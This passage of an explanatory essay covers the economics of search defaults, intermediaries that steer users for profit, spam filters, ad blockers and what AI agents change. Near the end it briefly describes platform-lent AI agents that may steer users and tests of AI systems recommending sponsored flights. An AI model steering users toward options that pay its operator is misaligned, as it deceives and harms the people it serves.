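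Defaults are harder to assess, because people who keep one may like it. Allcott and colleagues tested whether they do in an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96 per cent of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked some Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. They offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent did. A third of those people kept Bing once they were free to choose, and most of them said it was better than they had expected.

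Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46 per cent of those who had switched were still using it. Of those who kept it, 38 per cent said they preferred it, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

In the researchers' model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent. Google would still have most of the market, so defaults protect its lead but don't fully explain it. They also can't explain the early growth of Facebook, YouTube or Netflix, which people had to seek out. Defaults matter more once people are using a platform, where most keep the feed they are given.

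These explanations mostly account for different stages of the shift. Content and convenience brought people to the platforms, which could then learn from everyone's behaviour at once. Advertising gave many companies a reason to rank for something other than users' satisfaction, and defaults made users unlikely to look for another filter.

### When steering pays

A company that earns more from some options than from others still risks driving users away if it steers them. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, compare the practice to a supermarket putting the milk at the back, so that customers walk past everything else. In their model, an intermediary knows which of two shops a person would prefer, and sends them there first with probability q. Otherwise they visit the wrong shop first and then go on to the right one. People use the service only if the cost of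 each visit, in time and trouble, is no more than

(H + (1 − q) × L) / (2 − q)

where H is the value of a visit to their favourite shop and L the value of a visit to the other. The formula divides the total value they expect by the number of visits they expect to make.

Suppose H is 0.8, L is 0.2, and 100 people have visiting costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the intermediary is always accurate (q = 1), 80 people use it, and the 20 with the lowest costs visit both shops. If the intermediary earns 1 from a visit to the favourite and 3 from a visit to the other, its income is 80 + 60 = 140. If it is right only half the time, people with costs above 0.6 no longer use it, so it loses 20 users, a quarter of the total. The remaining 60 still reach their favourite shop, but 40 of them, up from 20, also visit the other one, so income rises by 29 per cent to 60 + 120 = 180.

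In that model, people know how accurate the service is before they use it. In practice, they often find out by using it, and then decide whether to come back. Suppose an intermediary earns 1 when a user buys the best match and 3 when the user buys a worse one. With honest recommendations, each user has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each purchase, so users make 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 purchases on average and bring in 10 each. The table shows what happens if the intermediary always steers users to a worse match.

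| Chance of leaving after each steered purchase | Average number of purchases | Total income per user |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (users don't notice) | 10 | 30 |
| 20% | 5 | 15 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |

Because the worse match earns three times as much, steering is profitable until it triples the rate at which users leave, to 30 per cent. An intermediary that values this year's income more than next year's would accept an even higher rate.

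Occasional steering can be profitable when constant steering would not be. If the intermediary steers one purchase in ten, its average income per purchase is 1.2. If users notice so rarely that their chance of leaving rises only to 11 per cent, each user brings in 1.2 ÷ 0.11 = 10.9, which is still more than an honest intermediary earns per user.

A fee from users makes steering less attractive. If each user also pays 2 per purchase, an honest intermediary earns 3 ÷ 0.10 = 30, and one that always steers earns 5 divided by the chance that a user leaves. Steering is now more profitable only if that chance is below 16.7 per cent, because losing a user also means losing the fee. *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) reaches the same conclusion about platforms that charge for access. It contrasts the New York Times, which charged readers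 and had moderate advertising, with the free Forbes website, which made readers click through full-page advertisements.

Competition protects users from steering less reliably than one might expect. In the 2013 model, competing platforms steer at least as much as a monopoly does, and they steer more when users see them as less interchangeable. Steering can also have benefits. In the earlier model, it can lead shops to lower their prices, because more of their visitors would have preferred another shop.

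If users can't see how often the intermediary steers them, it can always earn more by being slightly less accurate than they expect, and users who realise this will treat its recommendations as worthless. An honest intermediary would therefore benefit from making a promise that outsiders could check. OpenAI's promise of answer independence is hard for outsiders to check.

### Whether users leave

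In the simulation in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022), recommending for profit alone failed in the long run, and putting consumers first was more profitable the higher their expectations were. But the simulated consumers followed fewer recommendations as their trust fell, and real users may not react as strongly.

Allcott and colleagues tested whether worse results drive users away, using some of the Google users they had paid to try Bing. A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's organic results, and people rated the results as less relevant. Yet Bing's share of users fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance, though the true fall might have been as large as 9 points. Internal Google experiments, cited in the US antitrust ruling, also suggested that much worse results would cost the company little revenue. If users are generally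 this slow to leave, a platform can profit from steering them even when that makes its results much worse.

Users can check a platform's recommendations instead of leaving, but making checking quicker may not protect them. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) models a platform that earns more from a risky product than from a safe one, and users who can spend time checking the risky one. Quicker checking never leads to more false recommendations if the platform decides case by case, but it can if the platform commits to a policy in advance and some users are careful while others are naive. Careful users will check regardless of the policy, so the platform gains less by earning their trust and has more reason to exploit naive users, who never check.

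Even a ranking rule that seems to favour shoppers can harm them once sellers respond. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (Li, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that rewarding low prices more strongly in the ranking can raise every price if products differ enough in quality. The rule shifts visits away from better, more expensive products. Shoppers then expect to gain less from further searching and stop sooner, so sellers lose fewer customers when they raise prices.

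### Spam filters and advertisement blockers

Spam filters are one of two kinds of filter that have served users on a very large scale. In the early 2000s, some ran on the user's own computer and learned from that person's mail. Suppose someone receives equal amounts of spam and wanted mail, and the word "mortgage" appears in 20 per cent of the spam and 1 per cent of the wanted mail. A message containing the word then has a 20 in 21 chance of being spam. The chance would be much lower for a mortgage broker, whose wanted mail often contains the word.

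Large e-mail providers later moved most spam filtering to their central servers and pooled reports from their users. Recommendation was centralized too, but spam filtering kept serving the user because spammers don't pay the provider and their messages annoy people it wants to keep. E-mail is also an open standard, so the whole message arrives before the filter has to judge it. The provider's interests diverge from the user's when it sells advertising itself. Gmail, for example, blocks spam but places its own advertisements among the messages in its Promotions tab.

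An advertisement blocker checks the files a web page tries to load against a shared list of known advertising addresses and stops those that match. The same list works for almost everyone, so the blocker doesn't have to learn its user's tastes. eyeo, which makes Adblock Plus, estimates in its *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) that 1.1 billion people used a blocker in late 2025, counting anyone who has chosen to use a product that offers blocking. According to eMarketer's *FAQ on ad blocking*, 21 per cent of consumers in one international survey said they used a blocker regularly.

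Adblock Plus also shows how a user's filter can come to serve someone else as well. Since 2011 it has let through "Acceptable Ads", which must meet rules on size and placement, unless the user turns the exception off. Williams wrote in *Acceptable Ads explained* (2016) that about 90 per cent of participants paid nothing. The company charged only those who would gain more than 10 million ad views a month, and The Next Web (2015) put the fee at 30 per cent of the extra revenue. Fortune (2016) reported that Google and Amazon were among those paying.

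Users could easily leave, and several people who commented on Williams's post said they would. But eyeo reports that 96 per cent of the more than 400 million people whose blockers include the exception have it switched on. Some like the compromise, and many have probably never looked at the setting. The filter still serves these users, because they see fewer intrusive advertisements than they would without a blocker, but it now serves advertisers too.

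Blockers also depend on the browser they run in, and Google, which makes Chrome, earns much of its money from advertising. Chrome's older extension system let a blocker examine each request as it happened. The newer system requires the blocker to give the browser a list of rules in advance. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) says this change worried users and the makers of blockers. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that Chrome disabled the older extensions in July 2025 and was due to remove the last of them from its store on 31 August 2026. One of them, uBlock Origin, still had at least 14 million users that June, according to eMarketer's *Chrome’s ad-blocker phaseout gives advertisers more visibility—and a tougher audience*.

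Blockers written for the new system still run in Chrome, and people can move to Firefox or to Brave, a browser that blocks advertisements by default and passed 100 million monthly users in October 2025. YouTube began warning people who used blockers in 2023 and was deliberately slowing videos for them by June 2025, probably with less success than it hoped. In a survey of 1,000 American users reported by eMarketer, 11 per cent said YouTube's campaign made them less likely to use a blocker, and 22 per cent said it made them more likely to look for one.

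A filter that serves its user thus seems most likely to survive when it can get the material without the sender's permission, does much the same job for everyone, costs little to run and needs almost no attention from the user. Feed readers could get the material but left users to do most of the filtering, while Gobo did more of the filtering but could not get friends' posts. A filter also needs somewhere to run, which is easier to find when several companies make browsers or offer e-mail.

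### What language models change

Language models weaken the argument from pooled data. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) points out that a conventional recommender accepts only certain kinds of information, while an AI agent can learn from anything its user tells it. Someone can say that they liked a film's slow pace but hated the ending, and get sensible suggestions on the first day. The model has still learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing, but everyone who uses it benefits. Unlike Ringo, a new agent can therefore be useful before it has thousands of users.

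People can describe their tastes more easily for some decisions than for others. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a person selling a house, who mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, with a buyer, who may care about dozens of things and be unable to rank them. Users also have to know what to ask for. In Maier and colleagues' tests, a request of no more than thirty tokens almost eliminated sponsored flights, but few travellers would think to add it.

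Running costs are a bigger obstacle for agents than they were for blockers, because an agent uses computing power on every task. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that companies might charge more for tasks that need more computing, or might offer agents free and fund them with advertising. People can avoid advertising-funded agents by running an open-weight model on their own machine, but then they have to buy the hardware and set it up.

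Personal agents also still have trouble getting access to platforms. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, distinguish "bring-your-own" agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent has better access to the platform's data and needs no setup, but it may steer users and ignore offers elsewhere. A user's own agent can compare several shops if they allow it in.

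Some people might pay for an assistant that better protects their interests. American users surveyed for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) put the highest price on keeping other humans, rather than AI models, out of their conversations. They were answering hypothetical questions about privacy, so the results don't show that people would pay for impartial recommendations.

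Defaults could also favour whichever assistant comes with a phone or browser. Allcott and colleagues' results for search suggest that asking people to choose at the outset would change little, because they don't know what the alternatives are like. In their model, making Bing the permanent default would raise its share by 39 percentage points but cost consumers $73 each a year, since many would be stuck with a search engine they liked less. Making Bing the default temporarily and then asking people to choose would reduce Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before. A similar trial period might help an independent assistant, if it were good enough for people to keep.
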